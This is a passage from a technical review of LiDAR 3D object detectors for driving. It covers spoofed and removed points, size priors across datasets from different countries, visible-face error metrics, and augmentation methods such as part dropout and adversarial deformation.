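Six settings add a fake car made of 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points copied from a real one. The fake car either keeps its position relative to the sensor or stays fixed on the road. It counts as detected if the detector draws a box around it with an IoU of at least 0.7. The other six settings remove 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, centred on a real car. The real car counts as lost if no box reaches the same IoU.

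The table compares the models on unaltered scans, on the densest fakes fixed on the road, and on 60-degree sectors with 90% of the points removed.

| Model | Scans used | mAP, unaltered | Fakes accepted | Real cars lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| LoGoNet | 1, plus cameras | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
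| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 1, plus boxes from 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Models that accept more fake objects when points are added tend to lose fewer real cars when points are removed. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models in every setting and averaged each model's ranks separately for added and removed points. The two averages were negatively correlated (R² = 0.87).

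Newer detectors clearly still report fake cars, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they are harder to fool than the older ones, because the two tests use different fakes and different criteria for a detection. Sun and colleagues counted any sufficiently confident detection at the right place, while ATLAS also requires an accurate box. With the sensor spacing used earlier, the rear of a real car returns about 360 points at 17.5 m, so ATLAS's densest fakes have at least as many points as a real car at a similar distance. ATLAS also deletes any points behind each fake point on the same line of sight. A detector that uses only LiDAR may be unable to tell such a fake from a real car, in which case accepting it isn't a shortcut. The models accepted 7% to 23% of the sparsest fakes, which are closer to those in Sun and colleagues' test.

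LoGoNet accepted as many of the densest fake cars as DSVT, which uses no camera images, even though LoGoNet's own images showed no car where the fake was. Like the networks that ignored the view from the sensor, it made little use of evidence that the object was fake.

### Whether detectors must trade one error for the other

The correlation makes sense if detectors differ mainly in how much evidence they require. Suppose a detector reports a car whenever it finds at least k car-like features. A fake car has six of them, and a real car that has lost most of its points has four. No value of k lets the detector report the real car and reject the fake. It reports both when k = 3, only the fake when k = 5, and neither when k = 8.

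A detector of this kind can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Free space inside the box provides a different kind of evidence, which can expose a sparse fake without requiring more evidence for a real car. CARLO used this kind of evidence to remove most fakes, while average precision on ordinary scans stayed the same or improved.

It is less clear how well ATLAS supports this explanation. The comparison includes only nine models, and they are not independent, because both versions of MSF and PTT start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes. Ranking the models also treats small differences the same as large ones. In one removal setting, eight of the nine models lost 99% or 100% of the cars, so their order means almost nothing.

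The models also form two groups. The multi-scan models accept more fakes and lose fewer cars than the single-scan models. Ranks recalculated from the published percentages give an R² of about 0.87 among the five single-scan models, so the pattern isn't only a difference between the groups. Among the four multi-scan models, R² is about 0.36. Neither figure is reliable with so few models.

A more serious problem is that both measures count a detection only if its box reaches an IoU of 0.7. Suppose two detectors report every fake and every depleted real car, one with boxes at an IoU of 0.75 and the other at 0.65. ATLAS would count the first as accepting every fake and losing no real cars, and the second as accepting no fakes and losing every real car. Yet both need the same evidence to report a car, and they differ only in how well their boxes fit. Since models with a higher mAP usually fit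 boxes better, box fit could produce much of the correlation. Repeating the count at an IoU of 0.1 would show how much.

CenterPoint allows a cleaner comparison because ATLAS includes it with one scan and with four (CenterPoint-4f). The extra scans raised acceptance of the densest fakes from 32% to 45% and cut the loss of real cars from 77% to 59%. But four scans can contain more points from both the fake and the real car, so CenterPoint-4f may be getting more evidence for each, rather than needing less evidence to detect an object.

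Older scans affect detection less than the current one. In one removal setting, CenterPoint-4f lost about 47% of cars when only the current scan was altered, about 15% when only the three before it were altered, and about 90% when all four were altered.

Sun and colleagues provide independent support. They tested PointPillars and PointRCNN at several stages of training and found that the fakes succeeded more often as average precision rose. Their measure of success has no IoU threshold, so better-fitting boxes can't explain the result. But confidence usually rises during training, so with a fixed confidence threshold, a half-trained detector reports fewer cars, real or fake. A fairer test would set each detector's threshold so that all of them made the same number of false detections on ordinary scans.

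Zhang and colleagues blame detectors' weakness to fakes on ground-truth sampling, a common training method. It copies the points of labelled cars from one training scan into another, often ignoring what should block the sensor's view. Training then rewards the detector for reporting cars that break the same physical rules as a fake.

They gave PHiM a memory module that predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied, and trained it on 5% of the Waymo data. Its mAP on unaltered scans rose from 49.0 to 54.3, and it missed fewer real cars in all six removal settings, but it accepted more fakes in five of the six settings that added them. They argue that errors building up over time can't explain the extra fakes, because each attack was confined to one scan, and that ground-truth sampling is the likelier cause. That is plausible, but their evidence is indirect because they did not train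 the same detector with and without the copied cars.

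## How detectors size and place the parts they cannot see

Several of the experiments above count a badly fitting box as a missed car. Some misfit is unavoidable, because a detector infers a car's hidden sides from the typical car dimensions it has learned, called its size prior. Testing a detector in a country with larger or smaller cars shows how heavily it depends on this prior. This natural experiment uses real scans, without deleted or added points that could confuse the result.

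### How size errors turn into misses

If a predicted box lies entirely inside the true one and has the same heading, the IoU is the product of three ratios:

IoU = (l′/l) · (w′/w) · (h′/h),

where l, w and h are the true length, width and height, and l′, w′ and h′ are the predicted ones. Take a car 5.0 m long, 1.9 m wide and 1.7 m high, and a predicted box of 4.0 by 1.6 by 1.5 m. The ratios are 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88, and their product is 0.59. KITTI records a miss, since its threshold is 0.7, even though the detector found the car. The error in length alone would have left the IoU at 0.80.

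A box of the right size that sits 1 m too far forward is also a miss, with an IoU of 4/6, or 0.67.

Size and position errors are connected. Suppose a detector sees this car from behind, gets its width and height right, and makes the box 1 m too short. If it places the rear face correctly, the box's centre is 50 cm too close to the sensor. If it places the centre correctly, the box's rear face is 50 cm further away than the real bumper, so a following car has less room than the box shows. The IoU is 0.80 in both cases, although the second error is much more dangerous.

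### How often the points leave the size open

*LiDAR R-CNN* measured how often the points fail to show where a vehicle ends. It took about 4.4 million boxes that PointPillars had predicted on Waymo scans and made each one 1 m longer and 1 m wider. In 21.3% of cases the larger box contained no extra points, and in 42.5% it gained fewer than ten, mostly from the ground.

If a network refines boxes using only the points inside them, a box that fits and a box that is too large can give it exactly the same input, although only the second needs shrinking. *LiDAR R-CNN* avoids this by also giving the network each point's distance from the sides of the box. Refinement raised PointPillars' average precision on vehicles from 72.1% to 75.6% with these distances, and to 74.1% without them.

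But refining only the size raised it to 72.6%, while refining only the centre raised it to 73.7%. The distances give the network the size of the proposed box, not the length of the vehicle. If no pulse hit the far end, the network can infer the length only from how long vehicles with a similar visible part usually are. For example, the rear of a small hatchback suggests a short car.

### Training in Germany and testing in America

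Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, converted the nuScenes, Waymo, Argoverse (from Miami and Pittsburgh) and Lyft (from Palo Alto) datasets to KITTI's format. They trained PointRCNN and PIXOR on KITTI and on each of these four datasets, then tested every version on all five.

The average labelled car measures 3.89 by 1.62 by 1.53 m in KITTI and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 m in Waymo. A box of KITTI's average size placed entirely inside Waymo's average car would have an IoU of only 0.53.

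Accuracy fell sharply when the training and test datasets differed. On KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, PointRCNN had an average precision of 68.9% when trained on KITTI and 13.2% when trained on Waymo. On Waymo, it had 67.9% when trained on Waymo and 12.3% when trained on KITTI. The drop was smaller between American datasets. On Lyft, PointRCNN scored 65.5% when trained on Lyft and 53.8% when trained on Waymo.

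Detectors trained elsewhere found about as many cars on KITTI as the detector trained there, but drew poor boxes around them. When Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold, the transferred detectors scored about as well as the KITTI-trained one, and the scores levelled off below a threshold of about 0.4.

To see how much of this came from size, the team replaced the size of each detected box with the true size, keeping its heading and the centre of its base. In a separate experiment, they added the difference in average car size between the two datasets to every training box, stretched or shrank the points inside to match, and trained the detector further on the result. The table gives PointRCNN's 3D average precision on KITTI, in percent.

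| Trained on | Unchanged | True sizes substituted | Training cars resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 72.6 | – |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 51.0 | 40.5 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 47.3 | 31.0 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 49.4 | 57.9 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 60.6 | 47.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that car size is the dominant cause of the gap. This holds for Waymo, where substituting the true sizes cut the gap with the KITTI-trained detector from 55.7 points to 12.0. It is less clear for Lyft, where the gap fell only from 34.6 points to 23.2.

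However, substituting the true size does not correct the box's position. If a detector places the visible corner of a KITTI car correctly but gives the car Waymo's average dimensions, the centre of the box is about 46 cm too far along the car's length and 25 cm too far across its width. Shrinking the box around that centre gives an IoU of about 0.60, which is still a miss. Resizing the training cars can also correct the centre, which may be why it worked better than true sizes for Lyft. Resizing closed 68% of the gap for Lyft, 61% for Waymo, 35% for nuScenes and 24% for Argoverse, so size is a large part of the problem for all four datasets but not always most of it.

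Point density also matters. PIXOR trained on Waymo scored 10.0% on KITTI, even when judged from above, ignoring height. Resampling the scans as PointRCNN does, which reduces differences in the number of points, raised the score to 23.8%. PIXOR trained on KITTI scored 72.8% without resampling.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the average difference directly to the detector's output boxes, without further training. For the KITTI-trained PointRCNN on Waymo, average precision measured from above rose from 43.9% to 69.1%, but 3D average precision rose only from 12.3% to 13.1%. On the other three datasets, precision from above also improved, but 3D precision fell. The researchers attribute the failures to over-correction, because the detector had already partly adjusted its boxes to the new cars. The contrast between the two measures suggests that the over-correction was mainly in height,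 which is usually more directly visible in a scan than length.

### Training on cars of many sizes

Resizing the training cars requires knowing the average car size in the new place. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with random object scaling, which multiplies each training car's length, width and height by separate random factors and moves its points to match. A version of SECOND trained on Waymo scored 27.5% on KITTI without random scaling and 54.7% with it. Resizing the cars to KITTI's average gave 59.2%, and training on KITTI itself gave 73.5%.

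Random scaling adds no information about the sizes of German cars, unless the researchers chose the range of scaling factors to match them. Most of the improvement should therefore come from information in the test scans. When car sizes vary widely in training, predicting the usual size no longer works well, so training favors using the dimensions visible in the scan. The improvement is good evidence that the original detector underused some of those dimensions.

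Correcting for average car size should do little when two datasets' cars are already similar in size, and it did little for the Waymo-trained SECOND on Lyft and nuScenes. Its score stayed at 54.3% on Lyft and rose only from 17.2% to 18.6% on nuScenes. Versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes scored 68.8% and 34.9% respectively, so the remaining gaps must have other causes. nuScenes has a sparser sensor, and Yang and colleagues note that Lyft's annotators followed different labelling rules.

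Yang and colleagues then had the detector draw boxes on unlabelled KITTI scans and trained it on those boxes. This raised its score to 61.8% if it had first trained with random scaling, but only to 34.8% if it had not. A detector that draws boxes too large will keep doing so if it is trained on them.

### Scoring only the visible faces

A driver braking behind a car needs to know where its rear bumper is, and its exact length matters much less. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen*, therefore measured errors on the two sides of the box nearest the sensor. Seen from above, let V₁ be the nearest corner of the true box, V₂ and V₃ the corners next to it, and E₁₂ and E₁₃ the edges joining them to V₁. With primes marking the predicted corners, the error is

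G = |V₁′ − V₁| + d(V₂′, E₁₂) + d(V₃′, E₁₃),

where d is the perpendicular distance from a corner to an edge. The score is 1/(1 + G), with G in metres. It takes the place of IoU in calculating average precision, so at a threshold of 0.7 a detection counts only if G is below 43 cm.

This measure distinguishes the two boxes from the earlier example, which were both 1 m too short. The box with its near face in the right place has a G of 0 and a score of 1. The box with the correct centre has both corners of its near face 50 cm off, so its G is 1 m and its score is 0.5, which counts as a miss.

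SECOND's average precision on KITTI, scored on the visible faces of cars, was 53.3% after training on KITTI and 10.9% after training on Waymo. This drop suggests that the transferred detector misplaced the visible faces as well as the hidden ones. Resizing the training cars to KITTI's average size raised ordinary 3D average precision from 9.3% to 55.5%, but raised the visible-face score only from 10.9% to 20.5%. Much of the improvement in overlap therefore came without accurate placement of the visible faces.

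This is partly because detectors predict a box's centre and size as separate numbers, so an error in size moves the near and far faces equally unless an error in the centre compensates. A box of Waymo's average size centred on KITTI's average car sticks out by about 46 cm at each end and 25 cm on each side, including at the faces the laser measured.

Zhang and colleagues added a second stage, EdgeHead, which corrects the heading and the position of the nearest corner but not the size. Adding EdgeHead and training on resized cars raised their new visible-face score from 20.5% to 34.2% and ordinary 3D precision from 55.5% to 64.2%. The gain in ordinary 3D precision is more convincing, because they trained EdgeHead for almost exactly what the visible-face score measures.

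A control version of EdgeHead corrected the centre instead of the near corner. For SECOND trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI, without resized cars, the control raised the visible-face score from 9.8% to 10.1%, while EdgeHead raised it to 19.6%. The difference was smaller for SECOND trained on Waymo, where the control scored 12.1% and EdgeHead 14.7%. Both versions used the same scans, so the scans contained at least some information about the near corner that the original detector had used poorly.

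CenterPoint, which has no template boxes, did no better by this measure. After training on Waymo, it scored 9.5% for visible faces and 13.1% for ordinary 3D precision on KITTI, compared with 56.8% and 73.6% after training on KITTI. Removing the preset average size evidently doesn't remove the size prior. None of the detectors in these transfer tests is newer than 2021, so the gap may differ in current ones.

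The baseline also depends on training details. SECOND trained on Waymo scored 27.5% on KITTI in Yang and colleagues' experiments but 9.3% in Zhang and colleagues'. Size has a large effect in both studies, but exactly how large depends on more than the detector.

### Predicting corners and completing shapes

Predicting corners can also help when a detector is trained and tested in the same country. Meng, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Encoding and Annotating of 3D Bounding Box* that the centre of a car often lies in empty space, while the corners facing the sensor usually have many points around them. They changed PointRCNN to predict corners and report a gain of 3.5% in average precision on KITTI.

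A single corner is an unreliable reference because a small error in heading rotates the whole box around it. Meng and colleagues compared five ways of describing the box and found that predicting all four corners worked best, since errors in individual corners partly cancel when the network fits a rectangle to them. The network must still infer the far corners, so when only a car's rear is visible, this method has no more information about the car's length than one that predicts the centre.

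Other detectors first estimate the missing surfaces. BtcDet, the detector from *Behind the Curtain*, predicts which hidden regions an object occupies. It then combines these predictions with the measured points, so it can distinguish space that is probably empty from space the laser could not reach.

*Shape-Prior-Based Point Cloud Completion for Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds points to incomplete objects. The method overlays all the labelled cars in KITTI to make one prototype of 2,048 points, and makes smaller prototypes for people and bicycles. The network groups the points of each object in a new scan, estimates the object's centre and heading, and aligns the object with the prototype. It then copies some of the prototype's points into the places where the object has none.

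The method copies points in proportion to the number already on the object. If the object has N points and the prototype has N_p, each empty cell receives a fraction N/N_p of the prototype's points in that cell. Apart from rounding, this can at most double the object's points, so a distant car with 44 points would gain no more than about 44 and remain sparse.

Completion barely improved car detection. On moderate-difficulty cars in KITTI's validation set, the detector FSDV2's average precision rose from 81.6% to 81.9%. On the test set, FSDV2's precision fell slightly for easy and hard cars, and VoxelNeXt's fell by 1.4 points for easy cars. The prototype may add little because a detector trained on KITTI has already learned the typical shape of its cars.

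The prototype is itself a rather rigid size prior. It would give even a 5.3 m American pickup the outline of a typical German car. The evaluation covered only KITTI, where this assumption usually holds, so it doesn't show whether completion would help or harm a detector outside Germany. Testing the same prototype on Waymo would be a good way to find out.

### Labels for faces nobody measured

Human annotators have the same difficulty as detectors. Meng and colleagues write that an annotator often has to infer a car's centre from its visible boundaries. If only the rear is visible, the labelled length depends partly on how long the annotator thinks such a car should be.

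One proposal is for annotators to click only the corners they can see. Two corners on a long side fix the length and heading, two on a short side fix the width and heading, and three corners fix all three. A car labelled only at its two rear corners therefore has no labelled length, which matches what the scan shows better than a complete box would. Meng and colleagues report that a detector trained on such labels reached 83% of the accuracy of one trained on complete boxes.

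Errors in ordinary labels limit what a benchmark can measure. If a car is 4.5 m long but an annotator labels it as 4.1 m, a detector that predicts the true box gets an IoU of 0.91. The detection still counts, but there is less room for other errors. A detector that has learned the annotators' habits could score higher than one that predicts the true length. The visible-face score avoids part of this problem because annotators can place the near faces directly from the points.

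Other moments in a recording can help, since a car seen from behind may later show its side. *AmodalBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this to label objects automatically. It picks the camera image in which an object appears largest and generates a complete 3D shape from it. It then links the LiDAR points to places on the shape by matching pictures of the shape to the real images, and calculates the scale, heading and position that fit best. It combines points from many moments for parked objects, but for moving ones it estimates the size once and keeps it fixed across scans.

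A detector trained on these labels reached an mAP of 42.8% on nuScenes, compared with 28.7% for one trained on labels from OV-SCAN, an earlier automatic method. Precision on cars rose from 62.2% to 68.4%, and on buses from 19.9% to 51.4%. The larger improvement for buses makes sense because nuScenes matches boxes by their centres. If only the rear of a 12 m bus is visible and its box is 4 m too short, the centre of the box is off by 2 m. But the comparison is between complete labelling systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the generated shapes.

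AmodalBox still needs a size prior. Its fitting step penalises scales far from the typical size for each category, and the generated shape also reflects what the image model has learned about similar objects. Unlike a single average for all cars, this learned prior can depend on the particular vehicle in the image. For example, a picture of the back of a long estate car contains clues to its length.

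### When the size prior is a shortcut

Detectors can reasonably use typical dimensions for a face that the sensor cannot see, because the planner needs a complete box. For a car seen from behind, the best available estimate of its length is the typical length of cars that look similar from behind.

A detector's size estimate should depend more on the scan when the scan measures size more precisely. Suppose a detector has learned that cars are 3.9 m long with a standard deviation of 40 cm, and a side view measures length with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The best combination weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance, so the measurement gets about 94% of the weight. For a 4.8 m car seen from the side, the estimate is 4.75 m. From behind, where the scan doesn't measure length, the estimate for the same car is 3.9 m. Even a detector that combines its information correctly will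 therefore be 5 cm out from the side and 90 cm out from behind.

The transferred detectors don't seem to behave this way. KITTI's average car is 0.81 times as long, 0.77 times as wide and 0.85 times as high as Waymo's. If a KITTI-trained detector measured the rear of a Waymo car correctly and got only the length wrong, its box would have an IoU of 0.81, enough for a hit. If it saw the car from the side and got only the width wrong, the IoU would be 0.77, also enough. So errors in hidden dimensions alone can't explain why average precision fell to about 12%. The detector must also have made errors in dimensions or positions that the sensor could often measure.

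The main objection to this argument is that the two datasets may label cars differently. Waymo's average width of 2.11 m is large for a car body, but its class includes trucks, and its boxes may also include parts such as wing mirrors that KITTI's leave out. A detector trained on boxes that include mirrors isn't ignoring evidence when it draws wide boxes on KITTI's German scenes. Wang and colleagues argue that the size differences come from the cars, because most boxes fit tightly around the points inside. But a box that includes mirrors can also fit tightly. Relabelling a few hundred cars from both datasets under one set of rules would show how much of the size difference remains.

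Labelling differences explain the random scaling and EdgeHead results less well, because those detectors were trained on the same dataset and did better once training encouraged them to use visible surfaces more. These results and the fall in the visible-face score make a fairly strong case that the size prior overrides measurements. The prior works on cars like those in training but fails on another country's cars, so it fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. It affects how detectors measure cars more than whether they find them, since most of the lost detections returned at a lower IoU threshold.

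A more direct test would sort the size errors by viewing angle. If a transferred detector got the length wrong mainly from behind and the width wrong mainly from the side, it would be using its prior sensibly, to fill in the dimension hidden from view. If the errors were about equal from every angle, it would be largely ignoring the visible points. Wang and colleagues separate their results by distance and by how much of the car is hidden, but not by viewing angle.

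### Pedestrians and cyclists

The transfer studies by Wang, Yang, Zhang and their colleagues tested only cars, so they don't show whether a detector trained on one population of pedestrians predicts poor boxes for another. Children would be an important case. If a detector gets a child's height right but predicts an adult's 60 by 60 cm footprint when the true footprint is 40 by 40 cm, the IoU is 0.44, below KITTI's threshold of 0.5. If it also gets the visible width right and only the hidden depth wrong, the IoU is 0.67 and the child counts as detected.

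In experiments within single datasets, completing shapes from prototypes improved detection of pedestrians and cyclists more than cars, which suggests that hidden shape matters differently for the three classes. With FSDV2 on KITTI's validation set, average precision at moderate difficulty rose by 2.6 percentage points for pedestrians, 2.5 for cyclists and 0.3 for cars. The improvements on the test set were smaller, at 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points. Pedestrians and cyclists have fewer LiDAR points than cars, so any plausible extra points may help the detector find them, whether or not those points make the box size more accurate.

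*LiDAR R-CNN* gives a different result for pedestrians. When one network refined PointPillars' boxes for all three classes using the distances to the box's sides, precision rose from 71.6% to 73.4% for vehicles and from 64.4% to 66.8% for cyclists, but stayed at 70.6% for pedestrians. The distances made the most difference for cyclists, since refinement without them gave 72.1% for vehicles, 62.2% for cyclists and 69.2% for pedestrians. A cyclist's length is hidden from behind, much as a car's is, while a pedestrian's hidden depth is only a few tens of centimetres. Ordinary bicycles vary little in length, so a prior should work well for most of them. Even a 2.5 m cargo bike in a 1.8 m box would have an IoU of 0.72 if the box were otherwise correct.

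Automatic labelling has been less successful for bicycles. On nuScenes, the detector trained on Lee and colleagues' labels scored 63.2% for pedestrians, better than any of the earlier methods they compared. For bicycles it scored 29.4%, below the 34.7% of an older method called Find n' Propagate. A bicycle's thin frame returns few points, possibly too few to align even a realistic generated shape with.

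## Training detectors to use more of the object

Random object scaling helped detectors transfer between countries because guessing the usual size no longer kept training error low. The same approach can test reliance on particular regions. If a detector depends on a car's roof only because nearly every car in training had an ordinary one, training it on cars with missing or misshapen roofs should make it better at detecting altered cars and hardly worse at detecting ordinary ones. If its accuracy on ordinary cars falls sharply, the roof was probably providing information that the detector can't get from the rest of the car.

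The reverse inference is weaker, because a retrained detector can improve on altered cars without changing which points it uses.

### Deleting and swapping blocks

*Part-Aware Data Augmentation for 3D Object Detection in Point Cloud* (Choi, Song and Kwak, 2020) divides each labelled car in the training scans into eight blocks, and each pedestrian and cyclist into four. The blocks turn with the object, so each block always contains roughly the same parts.

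The PA-AUG method alters these blocks at random in five ways. Dropout deletes one block's points. Swap replaces a block's points with points from the same block of another object of the same class, stretched to fit. Mix adds the other object's points to the original ones. Sparsify thins out dense blocks, and Noise adds a few random points.

They tested PointPillars on three altered versions of KITTI's validation scans. The first lacks a random dense area of every object. They deliberately chose these areas differently from the training blocks. The second keeps only 30% of each scan's points. The third shifts every point at random, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. The table gives average precision on KITTI's hardest cars and the percentage points lost on each altered version.

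| Training | Unaltered scans | Loss, dense area deleted | Loss, 30% of points kept | Loss, points shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.4 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
| Dropout | 68.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| Swap | 66.7 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| Mix | 67.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.9 |
| Sparsify | 67.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 27.6 |
| Noise | 66.0 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| All five | 67.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Dropout halved the loss from deletion without reducing performance on ordinary scans. This version of dropout removed one of the eight blocks from every training car, although some of those blocks would have been empty anyway. In a separate comparison averaged over three runs, dropout raised precision on cars of moderate difficulty from 68.7% to 72.2%. PointPillars could evidently learn to detect cars with any one block missing, as the habit explanation predicts.

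But Mix and Sparsify never delete a whole block, and they reduced the loss almost as much. Dropout also helped when the test thinned the entire scan, which leaves some points on every part. PointPillars may simply have learned to detect objects from fewer points, wherever those points are.

Choi and colleagues argue that knowing the parts is critical, because random blocks helped much less. Precision on easy cars was 80.3% with standard training, 80.6% with blocks of random size and position, and 83.7% with regular blocks. However, this comparison used all five operations together. With random blocks, Swap can put part of a bumper where a door should be, so the poor result may have little to do with deletion.

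Dropout could also make detectors easier to fool. It removes points from a car even though nothing blocks the sensor's view of them, and trains the detector to draw the box anyway. The sparse fake cars that Sun and colleagues inserted into scans are also missing points that nothing blocks. A detector trained with dropout might accept more of these fakes, which would be easy to check.

### Sliding points along the laser's path

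In *3D-VField*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of training cars without adding or removing points. They filled a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, 20 cm apart, that set how far and in which direction nearby points moved. They then adjusted the arrows to make PointPillars miss as many cars as possible. Each point could move only along its line of sight to the sensor, and each arrow could be at most 30 cm long. Neighbouring points moved by similar amounts, so the cars' surfaces looked dented but not broken up.

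The same set of arrows can deform many cars, whereas most attacks need a new calculation for each one. The team made six sets for each of 12 viewing directions, then retrained detectors with one deformed car per scene. When they deformed every car instead, PointPillars' precision on ordinary KITTI cars fell from 77.1% to 59.3%. Choi and colleagues could alter every car without hurting performance, perhaps because deleting one block leaves the others unchanged.

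To test the retrained detectors, the team built CrashD, a set of simulated scans with 46,936 cars. It includes 12 ordinary models and 7 rare ones, such as muscle cars and a wedge-shaped sports car. The team crashed the cars into one another in a driving simulator and scanned each damaged car with the damage facing the sensor. They then scanned the same car, repaired, in the same place, so that only the damage differed. The table gives average precision before and after retraining, in percent. All the detectors were trained on KITTI.

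| Test cars | PointPillars | SECOND | Part-A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, moderate | 77.1 → 77.1 | 78.7 → 78.6 | 79.2 → 79.3 |
| Ordinary, intact | 65.2 → 68.0 | 72.7 → 76.5 | 83.1 → 88.8 |
| Ordinary, damaged | 43.7 → 52.9 | 56.7 → 60.5 | 63.3 → 73.8 |
| Rare, intact | 34.1 → 43.4 | 41.9 → 47.5 | 74.0 → 81.1 |
| Rare, damaged | 22.5 → 30.4 | 32.8 → 36.1 | 52.3 → 61.3 |

Every detector improved on altered cars and stayed the same on KITTI. On real American cars in the Waymo dataset, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, precision rose from 40.9% to 44.6% for PointPillars and from 49.8% to 56.1% for Part-A². SECOND gained only one percentage point.

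Comparison with the repaired cars shows how much of the improvement concerns damage. Damage to ordinary cars lowered PointPillars' score by 21.5 points before retraining and 15.1 afterwards. It lowered SECOND's score by 16.0 points both times, so retraining made SECOND better at detecting the simulated cars in general but did not reduce the effect of damage.

### Damaged cars with poor boxes

These scores require an IoU of 0.7, but Lehner and colleagues also counted matches at 0.1. At 0.1, the standard PointPillars found 98.5% of the damaged ordinary cars, compared with 58% at 0.7. Retraining raised these figures to 99.9% and 65%. Most of the damaged cars missed at 0.7 therefore had a box, but it fit poorly.

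Much of the misfit comes from the size prior. The team also tried resizing KITTI's training cars to CrashD's average dimensions, a correction Wang and colleagues had used between countries. This alone raised precision on damaged ordinary cars from 43.7% to 72.6%, far more than the deformations did, although it requires knowing the test cars' average size. Combining resizing with the deformations gave 87.3%, so the deformations clearly help too. But CrashD mainly tests how well detectors measure unfamiliar cars, and provides less evidence about which parts they need to find them.

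The effect on false detections was larger. Across CrashD, the standard PointPillars drew about 18,000 boxes that matched no car even at an IoU of 0.1, and the retrained version drew about 2,100. The scenes contain only cars, ground and crash debris. Some of the unmatched boxes may have been duplicates on cars the detector had already found, so it's hard to tell what the retrained version stopped responding to.

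Another of the team's experiments bears more directly on concentrated reliance. They estimated that a car's critical points were the ones a gradient-based attack moved furthest, and during training they deleted a tenth of the car's points, chosen from these. On CrashD, PointPillars' precision rose from 43.7% to 48.9% on damaged ordinary cars and from 34.1% to 41.4% on intact rare ones. It fell slightly on KITTI (77.1% to 76.9%) and Waymo (40.9% to 40.3%). The CrashD gains are what one would expect if PointPillars had neglected other useful points. But the retrained detector could now depend on a different set of points that is just as small, and checking this would require a new map of the points it relies on.

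More recent detectors also lose accuracy when points move. In nuScenes tests by Chandorkar and colleagues, an attack that shifted points cut the average precision of FocalFormer3D, a 2023 detector, by 38.9% on cars. On Waymo, the cut was 88.5%. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend training future models on adversarially altered scans, but they did not compare detectors trained with and without such scans.

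### Predicting a whole box from one region

Changing a detector's design can also change how it uses an object's parts. In *Object as Hotspots*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a detector in which a single occupied cell can predict the complete box. They reasoned that points on one part are often enough to identify an object.

The detector learns to respond only at a few "hotspots", the occupied cells nearest the object's centre. The limit per object is 64 divided by the volume of its box in cubic metres, so a 9.7-cubic-metre car has at most six. The detector also learns to predict which quarter of the object each hotspot lies in. When several hotspots predict overlapping boxes for the same car, the detector keeps the box with the highest confidence.

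On KITTI's validation scans at moderate difficulty, Chen and colleagues' detector had an average precision of 82.8% for cars (82.0% for SECOND), 72.6% for cyclists (61.6%) and 65.9% for pedestrians (64.2%). Its recall was higher than SECOND's however many points an object had, and the relative gain was greatest for objects with few points. Chen and colleagues did not test the detector on damaged or otherwise altered objects.

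The hotspot design limits the hotspots so that the network learns a minimal set of the most distinctive features, which does not really encourage a detector to use more of the object. Letting every occupied cell on the object serve as a hotspot left precision on cars almost unchanged, at 82.9%, but lowered it to 67.7% for cyclists and 62.1% for pedestrians.

When the team traced some car detections back to the cells that had produced them, every cell was at the car's front corner. Any part of the car could in principle have produced the box, so the detector seems to rely heavily on that corner. But the team showed only a few cars, and each cell's features combine information from a wide area, so a corner cell may also use points further along the car. Lehner and colleagues found a similar pattern in PointPillars, where the arrows at the front bumper harmed detection most. They think the sides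 mattered little because KITTI has few cars seen from the side.

### Teaching a network where each point belongs

In *From Points to Parts*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2019) explicitly trained Part-A², the third detector in the CrashD table, to predict where each point lies on its object. The prediction is three numbers from 0 to 1, which give the point's position across the width, along the length and up the height of the labelled box. A point in the middle of the roof is near (0.5, 0.5, 1). These labels are computed from the existing boxes, so they need no extra annotation.

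A second stage divides each proposed box into 14 × 14 × 14 cells, averages the predicted positions in each cell, and records which cells are empty. It then uses the whole arrangement to re-score and correct the box. For example, if points near the bottom of the box appear to belong to a roof, the box is probably too high, and the stage can lower it.

On KITTI's ordinary scans, the part labels raised average precision on moderate cars only from 79.0% to 79.5%. Part-A² and SECOND were half a point apart on KITTI, but on CrashD's intact rare cars, before any training on deformed cars, Part-A² scored 74.0% and SECOND 41.9%. Lehner and colleagues suggest that Part-A² may focus on the most relevant parts, such as wheels, and how they relate to one another.

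This is possible, but neither SECOND nor PointPillars has a second stage to correct its boxes, and CrashD scores depend mostly on how well the boxes fit. Damage also lowered Part-A²'s score on ordinary cars by 19.8 points, more than it lowered SECOND's. If Part-A² used more of the car, a dent in one place should affect it less. Testing Part-A² on CrashD with and without its part labels would separate the effect of the labels from that of the second stage.

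### Pasting objects into training scenes

All of these studies also trained detectors on scenes with pasted objects. According to *Real-Aug* (2023), this practice dates from SECOND in 2018. Before training, engineers store the points inside every labelled box. During training, the software picks some of these objects at random and adds their points and boxes to another scene, after discarding any that would collide with something else.

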